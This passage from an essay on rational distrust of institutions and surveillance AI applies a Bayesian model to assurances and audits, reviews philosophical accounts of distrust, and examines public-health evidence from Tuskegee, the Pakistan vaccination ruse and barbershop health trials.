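Suppose the department responds to its broken promise with a new assurance. A trustworthy department would certainly give one, but an untrustworthy department would too, say 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05. Each calculation in the table starts from 0.37, the level of trust after the broken promise.

| Evidence | Trustworthy body produces it | Untrustworthy body produces it | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
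|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives an assurance | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| Five years pass without a scandal | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| It passes an audit | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.64 |
| It fails the audit | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The assurance adds one percentage point to the listener's confidence whether or not the official is sincere, because the listener cannot see sincerity. Giving it more warmly would not change this. An assurance becomes informative only when a dishonest body would hesitate to give it, for example because breaking it carries a heavy penalty.

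Five years without exposed abuse are also weak evidence that an agency is trustworthy, though officials like to cite a clean record. The FBI's record on COINTELPRO looked clean until burglars took its files, and the Census Bureau's record on the Washington list looked clean until 2007. If an untrustworthy agency has an 80% chance of going five years without exposure, five clean years raise the resident's belief that the agency is trustworthy only to 0.42.

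The audit raises the resident's belief much more than an assurance does, and the 30% pass rate for unsound systems matters more here than the 90% pass rate for sound ones. Suppose the auditor is lenient and passes 80% of unsound systems. Sound systems still pass 90% of the time, but the resident's belief now rises only to 0.40, about as high as an assurance would raise it. An institution that announces it has passed an audit therefore tells the public very little until people know how often unsound systems pass.

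### The trust threshold

Whether a person should rely on a promise she believes is good with probability 0.64 depends on what she could gain or lose. Let G be what she gains by relying on a promise that turns out to be good, and L what she loses if someone breaks it. If she thinks the promise is good with probability p, relying on it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only when p is greater than the trust threshold, L/(L + G).

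The threshold for relying on the police is 0.5 when the possible gain and loss are equal. Suppose a shopkeeper who is a citizen wants the police to find his stolen van, and would mind them misusing his records about as much as he wants the van back. He relies on the department when his trust in it is 0.70 and stops when it falls to 0.37. He still won't rely on it after the assurance, but does so again after the audit. His neighbour has no legal status and risks deportation. If deportation would be nine times as bad for her as the help would be good, her threshold is 0.9. Starting from 0.37, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 15 to reach it. One audit like the one in the table has a ratio of 3. Two would raise her trust to 0.84 and three to 0.94, but only if the audits are independent. Three audits by firms that read the same documents from the same vendor provide evidence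 closer to that of one audit than three.

So two people can read the same evidence correctly and act differently. The neighbour was already below her threshold at 0.70, so the betrayal did not cause her refusal. A police chief would be wrong to think that a scandal cost him her trust and that he could win it back by returning things to how they were.

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*. They observe that people with money and security can risk trusting AI, while others may rightly find the risk too great or ask for more evidence. They conclude that policymakers should make sure the rewards of trusting AI exceed the risks for the worst-off. In terms of the formula, an institution can do this by producing better evidence, which raises p, or by lowering L, which doesn't require persuading anyone. If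 a city deleted its records so quickly that the neighbour would lose only one and a half times what she stood to gain if the promise were broken, her threshold would fall to 0.6, and a single good audit would be enough to meet it.

In Alsan and Wanamaker's model, a patient should see a doctor if her belief in the good world is above (q + c − 1)/(2q − 1), where c is the cost of the visit and good treatment is worth 1. If q is 0.8, a visit that costs 0.5 needs a belief above 0.5, and one that costs 0.7 needs a belief above 0.83. The cut-off falls as treatment becomes more valuable, so a man who was right to avoid a hospital for a check-up can be right to go there with chest pains.

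### Experiments on bare assurances

Survey researchers have studied for decades whether people discount assurances in this way, because they need strangers to answer personal questions and a promise of confidentiality is easy to make. Singer, von Thurn and Miller's *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995) pooled the experiments and found no support for the general idea that a stronger assurance gets more people to answer. Assurances did help when the questions were sensitive, and this effect was small but held up when the researchers controlled for other variables.

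Some assurances backfire. Mayer's (2002) review for the bureau, *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes three experiments from 1992 in which people were less willing to take part in a harmless survey when its assurance was more elaborate. The researchers thought a long promise made people expect embarrassing questions. In an older telephone study, reminding people about confidentiality led more of them to refuse to state their income. Listeners apparently wonder why anyone would need to give an assurance, and take it as a sign that there is something to worry about.

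Other studies in Mayer's review suggest that people hear promises of confidentiality but doubt that anyone will keep them. After an information campaign for a 1976 test census in Camden, New Jersey, about three-fifths of respondents remembered hearing that the law protects census answers, but they were not significantly more likely to cooperate. The researchers suspected that they should have asked people whether they *believed* the statement. In a 1984 survey, most respondents thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more willing to be interviewed, but 44% of those who disagreed said this was because nobody can guarantee such a promise.

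Advertising can evidently raise trust. During a publicity campaign for the 1988 census rehearsal, the share of people who agreed that they could trust the bureau's promise rose between January and March, among both Black and non-Black respondents. But nothing suggests that the bureau became more trustworthy in those two months, so the campaign seems to have reassured people without giving them better grounds for trust.

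Mayer wrote that the bureau had "a sound record for maintaining confidentiality" and that some people still did not believe its pledge. He reported the dispute over its wartime conduct fairly, and the documents he had seen did not settle it. The Washington list, which came to light five years later, showed that the doubters had judged the bureau more accurately than it had judged itself, though they had no evidence of the list either.

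These experiments differ from the situation of a surveilled community because most of them sampled the general public, and a person who ignores a survey loses nothing. They show that bare assurances have small and unreliable effects on ordinary people with little at stake. In the meta-analysis, however, assurances worked best where the questions were sensitive, perhaps because only people with something to hide read them closely. This may complicate the expectation that people with more at stake would respond even less.

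### Trust after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested what happens after a betrayal. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play a seven-round game for money. In each round, the player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was actually a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Players were told the partner's decision each round, whether or not they had passed the money.

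Every player therefore saw the same two betrayals and then the same good behaviour, and only the handwritten messages differed. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some received a promise ("I give you my word. I will always return $9 every round"), some an apology, some both and some neither.

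The lie did lasting damage. Among players who got no message before the third round, those whose partner had lied were 36 percentage points less likely to pass in round six than those whose partner had taken the money without lying. The researchers' model estimated a long-run gap of 37 points, so the gap was not closing. Taking the money in silence could mean greed, confusion or a misunderstanding of the game, but taking it after promising not to is hard to explain innocently. In the table's terms, the same act therefore has a more extreme likelihood ratio when it breaks a promise.

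A new promise raised the chance of passing in round three by 58 points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points if it had. By the later rounds the promise made little difference to anyone, because people were relying on their partner's good behaviour as evidence. The apology had no significant effect, but Schweitzer and his colleagues were cautious about this finding because it was a short written apology with no explanation or offer of repayment. Other experiments have found that apologies help. One they cite found that apologising works better than denial after an accusation of incompetence, but denial works better after an accusation of dishonesty. If that is right, an institution that has lied has an incentive to keep denying it.

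Players did not always reason as the model says people should. In round two, some players had just lost their money to a partner who had promised to return $12. When the partner wrote that they would "really" return $12 this time, these players were 35 percentage points more likely to pass than players who had received no message. Repeating the empty promise worked once, and the lying partners earned more in the first two rounds but less afterwards. An official who will leave office before the later losses might therefore be tempted to give empty assurances.

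The players seem to have known that the end of a relationship is risky. When the experimenters announced that round seven would be the last, passing fell sharply, even though the partner had by then behaved well four times in a row.

Still, these were students playing with anonymous partners for a few dollars. The design also made trust easier to recover, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge, because players who had stopped passing money still learned what their partner would have done. People who avoid a clinic or a police station do not get that information.

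### What philosophers mean by distrust

Given good evidence, the neighbour without legal status may come to see a 0.8 probability that the police will keep their promise, and still avoid the cameras. Philosophers disagree about whether she distrusts the police, and the answer affects what officials owe her.

Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King Jr., defines distrust as the confident belief that others will not act as justice requires. On this account, someone who expects the police to act justly does not distrust them. King distrusted white moderates, who sympathised with his cause but whom he found "more devoted to 'order' than to justice". He thought fear and inertia, rather than wickedness, would stop them from acting, so he organised protests and boycotts without waiting for them. Krishnamurthy argues that such distrust protects minorities from tyranny, much as constitutional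 checks and balances do.

On Katherine Hawley's account, you distrust someone if you believe she has committed herself to doing something but you don't rely on her to do it. Hawley doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be insulting to say that she distrusts them, because they never promised to. By this definition the neighbour does distrust the police, because they have made a promise and she isn't relying on them to keep it.

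OpenAI's promise about "U.S. persons" leaves out a student on a visa. On Hawley's account, she therefore cannot distrust OpenAI to keep that promise to her, unless the company has some unspoken commitment to people like her. She can only choose not to rely on the company. Evidence that OpenAI keeps its word would not answer her complaint that nobody promised her anything.

D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* questions whether believing in someone's commitment but refusing to rely on them amounts to distrust. Suppose your nephew has just qualified as a lawyer and begs to defend you in a difficult case. You are sure of his devotion but turn him down because he is inexperienced. It isn't obvious that you distrust him. D'Cruz also notes that distrust calls a person's character into question in a way that declining to rely on them need not. The neighbour at 0.8 seems to be declining to rely on the police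 rather than distrusting them. She has nothing against them but finds a one-in-five risk too high, so a chief who takes offence or tries to persuade her that his officers are decent people doesn't address her reason.

*On the Democratic Value of Distrust* (Matthes, 2015) uses Hawley's account to reply to Krishnamurthy. Matthes argues that people cannot simply choose their beliefs, so if distrust is only a belief, it may not lead to action. Someone might be convinced that an institution is unjust and still rely on it, in a sort of tragic apathy. If distrust includes a decision not to rely, perhaps along with resentment, it is easier to see how it moves people to act. Matthes also thinks Krishnamurthy understates the value of distrust. She considers it valuable when it happens to prevent tyranny, while he thinks a healthy distrust of elected representatives is part of what makes a society democratic,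 even when there is no tyranny to prevent.

This is persuasive about voters, but less so about people under surveillance, who often have no such choice. If a driver has only one road to work, driving past the town's cameras hardly shows that she trusts them or is apathetic about them. She can hold the belief Krishnamurthy describes without making the decision Matthes describes, and she can still refuse in other ways, such as by speaking at the council meeting.

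All these accounts start from a particular promise or a particular group's conduct. Brennan (2023), in *Skepticism, the Virtue of Preemptive Distrust*, argues that distrust under oppression usually starts earlier, as a general suspicion that others probably won't treat you decently, though you can't yet say how. He calls this pre-emptive distrust and thinks the scepticism behind it is a virtue, but one that the philosopher Lisa Tessman would call burdened, meaning a trait that people need to survive bad conditions but that also makes their lives worse. Constant checking tires the sceptic and cuts her off from people who would have treated her well, and she may become merely stubborn. In the model's terms, pre-emptive distrust is a low prior, which Brennan argues can be accurate and still harm the person who holds it.

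### Distrust of systems that pass the tests

People can reasonably distrust an AI system even after independent agencies have certified it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* gives the example of a health insurer that uses a certified system to predict people's future illnesses and set their premiums. A customer could reasonably distrust the system because the insurer would make money by overestimating her risk, even if it never does so. Much research on "trustworthy AI" instead assumes that people will, or at least should, trust a system once it meets a list of requirements such as fairness, transparency and robustness.

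The customer can take the certificate into account and still reasonably distrust the insurer. The certificate is good evidence about the model but almost no evidence about how the insurer will use it, so it should barely change her confidence in the promise that concerns her. A requirement with penalties for overcharging would give her more reason to believe that promise.

In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles and colleagues add that experts drew up the usual principles of trustworthy AI from a position in which the benefits are obvious and the harms abstract. They also remark that regulation is little comfort to people who know the law mainly as something that keeps them in their place. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that experiences of surveillance and exclusion can make distrust rational regardless of a system's formal compliance. *Decolonizing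 Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that communities with a history of being monitored may reject a speech system that recognizes their speech perfectly, especially if it is always listening.

There is also a narrower reason to doubt an AI system's advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that people are justified in not deferring to a system that has a poor record or whose reliability nobody has demonstrated. This is surely right, but a company can remove that doubt by demonstrating that its system is reliable, whereas the insurer can't fix its problem that way.

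### Can distrust become immune to evidence?

Treating distrust as rational could give people a reason never to change their minds. They could dismiss the agency's claim to be honest as what a liar would say, take the absence of leaks as evidence that it hides things well, and explain a clean audit by assuming that someone bribed the auditor. *Vices of Distrust* (Carter and Meehan, 2024) discusses a cluster of intellectual vices that keep people from trusting when they should.

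We can use the model to distinguish some of these cases. Before the audit in the table, the resident at 0.37 should expect the department to pass about 52% of the time. A pass would take her to 0.64 and a failure to 0.08, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.37. Her expected belief after seeing any evidence must equal her current belief, so if a failure would lower it, a pass has to raise it. A person who would treat a failed audit as proof of guilt and a passed one as proof of a cover-up is therefore making a mistake, however badly the department has behaved.

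If nearly every department passes its audit, good or bad, a pass should hardly change a sceptic's mind and a failure should change it a great deal. A sceptic who discounts good audits and takes bad ones seriously may therefore look biased when she is only right about the auditor. It is fair to ask her what result, from whom, would raise her estimate of a department, and by roughly how much. If she can answer before the audit takes place, her distrust is responsive to evidence.

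Distrust can also go wrong when people count the same evidence more than once. If a resident reads three articles about the same breach and treats them as three breaches, her trust drops from 0.70 to 0.04 when it should have stopped at 0.37. The same mistake can also benefit companies. Someone who heard the same assurance ten times and treated each repetition as fresh evidence would climb from 0.37 to 0.49 without learning anything new.

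Distrust also spreads. D'Cruz observes that doubts about competence can be limited to one area, so that you may distrust someone with your wiring but not your plumbing. Doubts about a person's good will tend to extend to everything they do. This is often sensible, since someone who doesn't care what happens to you in one matter probably doesn't care in the next. But distrust of one institution doesn't always justify distrust of another. The FBI's treatment of Black activists is good evidence about the FBI, some evidence about a police department that works closely with it, and almost none about the public library.

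Unlike the students in the trust game, people who withdraw from an institution stop seeing how it behaves, so they never see the evidence that would correct a mistaken distrust. Distrust reinforces itself even more directly in speech recognition. Users who give up on a system no longer correct its errors or supply examples of how they talk, so it keeps working badly for them, which strengthens their reasons for leaving.

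Institutions should give people evidence without making them take the risk first. A city can publish its search logs for everyone, including residents who avoid its cameras. It can also start with small requests. A person who would never give an agency her address might let it text her about bin collection and see what happens.

Even when distrust is rational, it leaves the neighbour worse off in some ways. If she stays away when the promise has a 0.64 chance of being good, then nearly two times out of three she gives up help she could safely have had. She is still right to stay away, because relying on the promise would bring an average gain of 0.64 against an average loss of about 3.3, counting the help as 1. But she is the one who goes without, and she faces this again every time she needs something. People who praise distrust as a democratic virtue do not always mention the burden on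 those who have to distrust.

D'Cruz has proposed a partial remedy he calls humble trust, which means doubting your own feelings of trust and distrust, staying curious about who might turn out to deserve trust, and trying not to distrust people who do. Surveilled communities would find this advice hard to take, because it asks those with the most to lose to take the first risk. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which D'Cruz co-wrote, asks institutions to practise humble trust instead. Systems that screen people for fraud or bad debts usually treat trusting a cheat as a far worse error than accusing an honest person, and set their thresholds accordingly. This is the neighbour's reasoning about L and G, applied by the stronger side. In Indiana, an automated welfare system of this kind cut off thousands of people who were entitled to help.

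Such systems can also go uncorrected despite evidence that they are wrong. An agency that expects claimants to cheat will see many rejected claims as a sign that its software works. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, over missing money when the fault lay in its accounting software. The sub-postmasters could not inspect the software to prove this, but the Post Office could have had it checked.

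## Evidence from public health on how trust is lost and regained

Public health researchers have come closer than most to measuring the effects of a betrayal, because they can use clinic records, surveys and death certificates to compare how people behaved before and after it. Doctors and pharmacists have also run trials in which people who had avoided medical care returned to it.

### The Tuskegee study and its aftermath

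In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, to learn how untreated syphilis progresses. About two-thirds of them had the disease. The doctors attracted them with physical examinations, hot meals and burial money, and told them they had "bad blood". Most of the men believed they were getting treatment. The doctors continued the study after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse whom the men trusted, drove them to appointments and kept them in the study for decades. It ended in 1972, after the story leaked to the press. *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that by then 128 men had died of syphilis or its complications, 40 wives had caught the disease and 19 children had been born with it.

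Older Black men had been using doctors more in the years before the leak. According to Alsan and Wanamaker, 54% of Black men aged 45 to 74 had contact with a medical professional in the year before a 1963–64 survey, and 64% did by 1967–68, about twice the rise among white people. Death rates were converging too, but in the early 1970s the gap between Black and white men aged 55 to 74 began to widen again. The gap between Black and white women did not widen, and the gap between Black and white infants kept closing.

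A recession or a change in hospital funding could also cause a change that coincides with the disclosure, so Alsan and Wanamaker compared people by race and by distance from Tuskegee, before and after 1972. In an invented example, yearly doctor visits by older Black men near Tuskegee fall by 1.0 after 1972 and visits by older white men there fall by 0.3, so the gap widens by 0.7. Far from Tuskegee, the gap widens by 0.2 over the same years, for reasons that affect Black men everywhere. The economists would attribute the remaining 0.5 to the disclosure. They also ran the comparison with Black women in place of white men, and used the number of Black migrants from Alabama in an area as a second measure of closeness to the victims.

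"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men", by Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker, found that the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study was associated with more medical mistrust, fewer visits to doctors and hospitals, and more deaths among older Black men. Their estimates imply that Black men's life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, which would explain about 35% of the 1980 gap with white men and about a quarter of the gap with Black women. They think they may have underestimated the effect on doctor visits, because the Public Health Service, which ran the study, also sponsored the survey they used, and the men who mistrusted it most may have refused to answer.

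In Alsan and Wanamaker's model of beliefs, news of the Tuskegee study should have affected people less if they had already dealt with doctors, as women had when giving birth and some men had in the armed forces. The economists use this to explain why Black women's death rates showed no break in trend after the news.

Aaron Carroll doubted that explanation in The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). He found it hard to believe that Black men and women did not share their fears with each other. He also pointed out that a circle around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's care could have worsened for many reasons. If clinics were turning Black men away, visits would fall and deaths would rise even if the men's beliefs had not changed. Alsan and Wanamaker replied that they had never put the full blame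 on a single event.

Kaestner (2024) made a harsher criticism in Econ Journal Watch, a journal that publishes critiques of other economists' work. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, he re-examined the data and concluded that the original paper relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and gave no credible evidence that the disclosure raised Black men's mortality. He does find it plausible that the study created mistrust. Alsan and Wanamaker have not replied in the journal, and Klein, in *Sounds of Silence*, lists them among many authors who he thinks probably should have answered their critics. Their silence is not a concession, but the 1.5-year estimate should not be treated as settled. The claim that some Black men trusted doctors less after 1972 needs fewer assumptions and is easier to accept.

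Half a century after the Tuskegee syphilis study ended, Hou and colleagues found that COVID-19 vaccination rates in counties with many Black residents caught up with those in other counties more slowly the closer the county was to Tuskegee. Carroll's point about geography applies here too. Counties further from Tuskegee had higher vaccination rates whatever their racial make-up, so distance partly measures being outside the South. Hou and colleagues estimate that the racial difference disappears only about 750 miles from Tuskegee, a radius that includes Chicago.

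### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

The evidence from Pakistan is stronger, and what happened there is closer to what surveilled communities fear from AI. By the summer of 2010 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children in the compound to compare with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the purpose. In March 2011 they began vaccinating children against hepatitis B in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July The Guardian revealed the ruse.

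The Pakistani Taliban had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s, claiming that health workers were spies and that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They could now cite a real doctor who had worked for the CIA as evidence that health workers were spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compares children who were due for their vaccines before the news with children who were due after it. It then tests whether the difference was larger in districts where a coalition of Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

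The fall of 23% to 39% in that result compares districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support with districts at the 10th. People often misquote it as a fall across Pakistan. If half the children in both kinds of district would otherwise have had a vaccine, the figure means that 31 to 39 in 100 got it in the high-support districts, against 50 in the low-support ones. The figure would not capture any fall that was equal everywhere.

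In a longer 2021 version of the paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tested other explanations. Vaccination teams had been just as active in the strongly Islamist districts, so the change came from parents. Parents there also took sick children to formal doctors less often and to informal ones more. The fall in vaccination was larger for girls, which fits the rumour about sterilisation, and was concentrated in districts where many people did not trust or follow mainstream media. They also found some evidence against the idea that parents simply feared Taliban violence. A one-standard-deviation increase in Islamist support went with 0.8 more polio cases per district, about equal to the average number per district.

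The doctors at Tuskegee lied about the treatment itself, whereas the vaccine in Abbottabad was genuine and the deception concerned the purpose of the visit. Abbottabad is therefore the nearest health parallel to an AI system that a company or government offers for one purpose and uses for another. For example, a town buys a licence plate reader to find stolen cars, and police in another state use it to look for a woman who has had an abortion. In both cases, people can check the product without learning who else is using it.

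The CIA's vaccination ruse also harmed people far from the one city where a few workers carried it out. Parents lost trust in health workers who had no connection to the CIA, and children in distant districts missed their vaccines and caught polio. Similarly, if a city's translation app turned out to be sending conversations to immigration officers, a legal aid charity whose app kept conversations private would probably lose users too.

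Some of the beliefs that spread were false. The ruse was good evidence that a vaccination team might have a hidden purpose, but almost no evidence about what was in the polio vaccine. It still made the sterilisation story easier to believe. When people learn that an institution has hidden one thing, they become more willing to believe other accusations against it, including invented ones.

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover for gathering intelligence or genetic material. The promise is clear, but it covers only vaccination. A parent in Abbottabad could not rely on it if a nurse asked her for a blood sample in a nutrition survey, and she cannot check whether the CIA is keeping its promise about vaccination.

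Damage to trust can outlast the people who caused it. From the 1920s to the 1950s, French colonial doctors in central Africa ran campaigns against sleeping sickness in which they forcibly examined villagers and injected them with drugs that had severe, sometimes fatal, side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) found that people in the areas the campaigns visited most are still less likely to vaccinate their children or agree to a blood test.

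### How far history explains medical mistrust

Health researchers call distrust of doctors, hospitals and medical research medical mistrust, and they measure it with questionnaires. In one common questionnaire, the Medical Mistrust Index, people rate how far they agree with statements about health care organisations, including that such organisations have sometimes done harmful experiments on patients without their knowledge and that they don't always keep patients' information private. Both statements are true, and a person who knows about Tuskegee will agree and get a higher mistrust score for being well informed. A high score alone therefore cannot show that her suspicion is excessive. The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale instead covers the treatment of the respondent's own ethnic group, including whether doctors hide information from its members.

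Mistrust scales predict behaviour. Alsan and Wanamaker cite a study of 600 Black men, recruited in barbershops, in which mistrust was the most important measured factor in delaying care. More mistrustful men had two to three times the odds of putting off check-ups and tests for blood pressure and cholesterol. Like most such studies, this one relied on the men's own reports, and bad treatment by doctors could lead a man both to mistrust them and to avoid care.

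Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, reviewed 95 articles and concluded that mistrust is more than low trust, because it involves suspecting that doctors will do harm. They trace it to past abuses, such as Tuskegee and the forced sterilisation of minority women, and to poverty, poor access to care and bad personal experiences with doctors.

Black Americans appear to agree to take part in medical research about as often as white Americans do, which suggests that history alone does not explain medical mistrust. Wendler and colleagues (2006), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, reviewed 20 studies that recorded consent rates for more than 70,000 people. In the ten trials of clinical treatments, 45.3% of African Americans agreed to take part, against 41.8% of white people. In three studies that only interviewed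 or observed people, the figures were 82.2% and 83.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hispanic people agreed to join the treatment trials significantly more often than white people, at 55.9%.

These figures suggest that much of the shortage of Black participants arises because researchers don't ask them, or ask them badly. *A systematic review and meta synthesis of barriers and facilitators* (Hall, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that staff spend less time explaining clinical research to African American patients than to others. But consent rates count only people who were invited. Mistrust could still be keeping people out of research without showing up as refusals, because people who avoid hospitals are never invited.

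Ralph Katz and colleagues ran a set of telephone surveys called the Tuskegee Legacy Project. In the first, which covered 1,133 adults in four cities, Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white respondents to have a high fear of taking part in research, but they were just as willing to do it. In a later survey in three cities, Black respondents were nearly four times as likely as white respondents to have heard of the syphilis study, and two to three times as likely to say they would take part in research despite knowing about it. Katz and colleagues suggested that the news shocked white people more because it clashed with what they expected. The belief model leads to the same explanation, since news that confirms a low opinion cannot lower it very much. But people can easily say yes to an interviewer without following through, and Alsan and Wanamaker measured what people did.

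Historians who know Tuskegee well also resist blaming all distrust on it. Susan Reverby told The New York Times that people often use the name as a metaphor for structural racism. Alice Dreger said that African Americans who distrust the health system "see plenty of reasons all around them to do so". Some of those reasons exist in Macon County, where the study took place. Tulane University's *Health justice remains elusive 50 years after Tuskegee Syphilis Study* reports that the county lags behind the rest of Alabama in its supply of health care providers, and that life expectancy is 73.2 years there and 78.2 in Lee County. Care also affects survival from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Black patients survive longer than white patients when they receive equitable care, according to *They don't care to study it*.

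Some present fears are about data and could arise in people who have never heard of Tuskegee. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People*, which covers research on tissue samples from cancer patients, describes a study in which researchers assured Black patients that they would protect their information. The overwhelming majority still worried that someone would disclose it and that they could lose a job or insurance as a result.

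A lack of access can look like a lack of trust. *Self-reported COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and uptake* followed more than 1.3 million volunteers who used a smartphone app in the United States and Britain early in the vaccine rollout. People from ethnic minorities were more hesitant than white people, to a similar degree in both countries. But Black volunteers got fewer vaccinations only in the United States, and this was true even of those who said they were willing. In Britain the National Health Service invited people to get the vaccine and gave it for free, which may be why similar doubts did not lead to a similar gap. App users are not typical of either country, but the results suggest that Black Americans' attitudes were not the whole problem.

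Trust still accounted for part of the racial gap in vaccination. *Mediators of Racial Differences in COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance and Uptake* used a representative panel of Detroit residents and found that 58% of Black residents and 82% of white residents had been vaccinated by June 2021. The researchers estimated that 23% of the difference would disappear if Black residents trusted health care providers as much as white residents did. That is five or six of the 24 percentage points, if the researchers are right to treat trust as a cause.

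### Trials that changed what people did

Alsan went on to run an experiment in Oakland, California, which Medical Xpress (2017) described as an attempt to dig deeper into the mistrust that Tuskegee left. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani published the results in 2019 as *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* They recruited more than 1,300 Black men in barbershops and flea markets, and 637 of them came to a clinic that the researchers had set up. The researchers randomly assigned each man to a Black or non-Black doctor from a group of 14, all male.

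The clinic offered free measurements of weight and blood pressure, blood tests for diabetes and cholesterol, and flu vaccinations. Each man marked the services he wanted after seeing a photograph of his doctor on a tablet, and could change his choices after meeting the doctor. After seeing only the photograph, men with Black doctors and men with other doctors chose about the same number of services. After the meeting, the men with Black doctors were much more likely to accept each service, and the difference was largest for services that involved a needle. They accepted diabetes tests 47% more often and cholesterol tests 72% more often than the other men.

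Seeing a Black doctor on a screen made no measurable difference, but talking with one made a large difference. The men talked more about their health with Black doctors, and those doctors wrote more notes about them. It is unclear from the trial how much of the effect came from what the doctors did and how much from the men being more open with them. With only 14 doctors, a few unusually good or bad ones could also have affected the result. The researchers calculated that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in deaths from heart disease between Black and white men, assuming that the men who get tested also get treated.

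The barbershop trial provided treatment. Black men in the United States have a life expectancy of 67.6 years, compared with 74.0 for white men, according to *Exploring Health Priorities in the Barbershop*, and heart disease is their leading cause of death. For *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*, Victor and colleagues (2018) recruited 319 Black men with high blood pressure who regularly went to one of 52 barbershops in the Los Angeles area. In one group of shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist in the shop, who could prescribe drugs under an agreement with the customer's doctor and adjust them at later visits. In the other group, barbers encouraged customers to change their habits and see a doctor.

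After six months, systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) had fallen by 27.0 points among the men who saw the pharmacists, from 152.8 to 125.8, and by 9.3 points among the others, from 154.6 to 145.4. Some of the smaller fall is probably chance, since people who qualify for a trial because of a high reading tend to have a lower one next time. Pressure fell below 130/80 in 63.6% of the men who saw the pharmacists and 11.7% of the others. The improvement lasted through another six months of follow-up.

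Both groups in the trial had a trusted barber, though the trial has become famous as proof of what such a barber can do. In one group his advice led to a pharmacist in the barbershop, and in the other it led to an appointment somewhere else. The barber may have been essential, because the men might have ignored a pharmacist who came without his backing. But most of the men who received only the barber's encouragement still had high blood pressure.

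The racial gap in COVID-19 vaccination also narrowed, though this evidence is observational. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 38% of white Americans and 24% of Black Americans had received at least one dose by late April 2021. By July 2022 the figures were 64% and 59%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 5. These numbers are rough because many records omitted race. *COVID-19 Vaccination* gives a lower figure for Black Americans, 51.1% by February 2023. Hou and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed but did not close.

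It is difficult to say why, because several things changed at once. States had started with the very old, and fewer Black Americans live to that age. Then every adult became eligible, pharmacies and churches began giving the vaccine, and some employers required it. *Strategies That Promote Equity in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake for Black Communities* reviewed the first nine months and attributed much of the early gap to unequal conditions, including how easily people could get a vaccine. Hesitant people could also see that millions of others, including their neighbours, had been vaccinated safely, which is much better evidence than a statement that the vaccine is safe.

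### Messengers, access and conduct

Of the three things these studies changed, the messenger is the easiest for institutions to copy. A city could hire a respected pastor to speak for its cameras. In Oakland, though, the doctor's identity had an effect only once he was in the room, answering questions and doing something for the patient. Deceptive programmes have also used trusted or local messengers. The Tuskegee study depended on Nurse Rivers, whom participants trusted, and Afridi's local health workers did not know what they were part of. A familiar messenger is at least as useful to a dishonest programme as to an honest one, so a resident learns little about the cameras from seeing the pastor on a poster.

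Better access also matters for AI that people might want to use, such as a tool that translates a landlord's letter or helps with a benefits claim. If few immigrants use such a tool, the agency should check that it works in their language and on a cheap phone before concluding that they don't trust it. Better access doesn't help with a camera on a public road, which records people without any action on their part.

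The doctors' and pharmacists' methods are the most promising part to copy, and the hardest. A man in the Oakland clinic could accept the blood-pressure check and refuse the needle, so he could test the doctor on something small. The men in the barbershops saw a reading at each visit and could tell whether the treatment was working. A driver whose license plate enters a police database can't choose what to accept and doesn't see how her data is handled. Even if the department treated her data perfectly for ten years, she would have no experience of it, so whatever earned the pharmacists their patients' trust cannot work for her without some record of what the department did.

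The health trials' designers could also take for granted that persuading more men to take the pills would help them, because lower blood pressure is good for the men themselves. But a city that counted falling complaints about its cameras as a success would need to show separately that the cameras were good for the people who had stopped complaining.

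## Evidence from policing on conduct, cameras and contact

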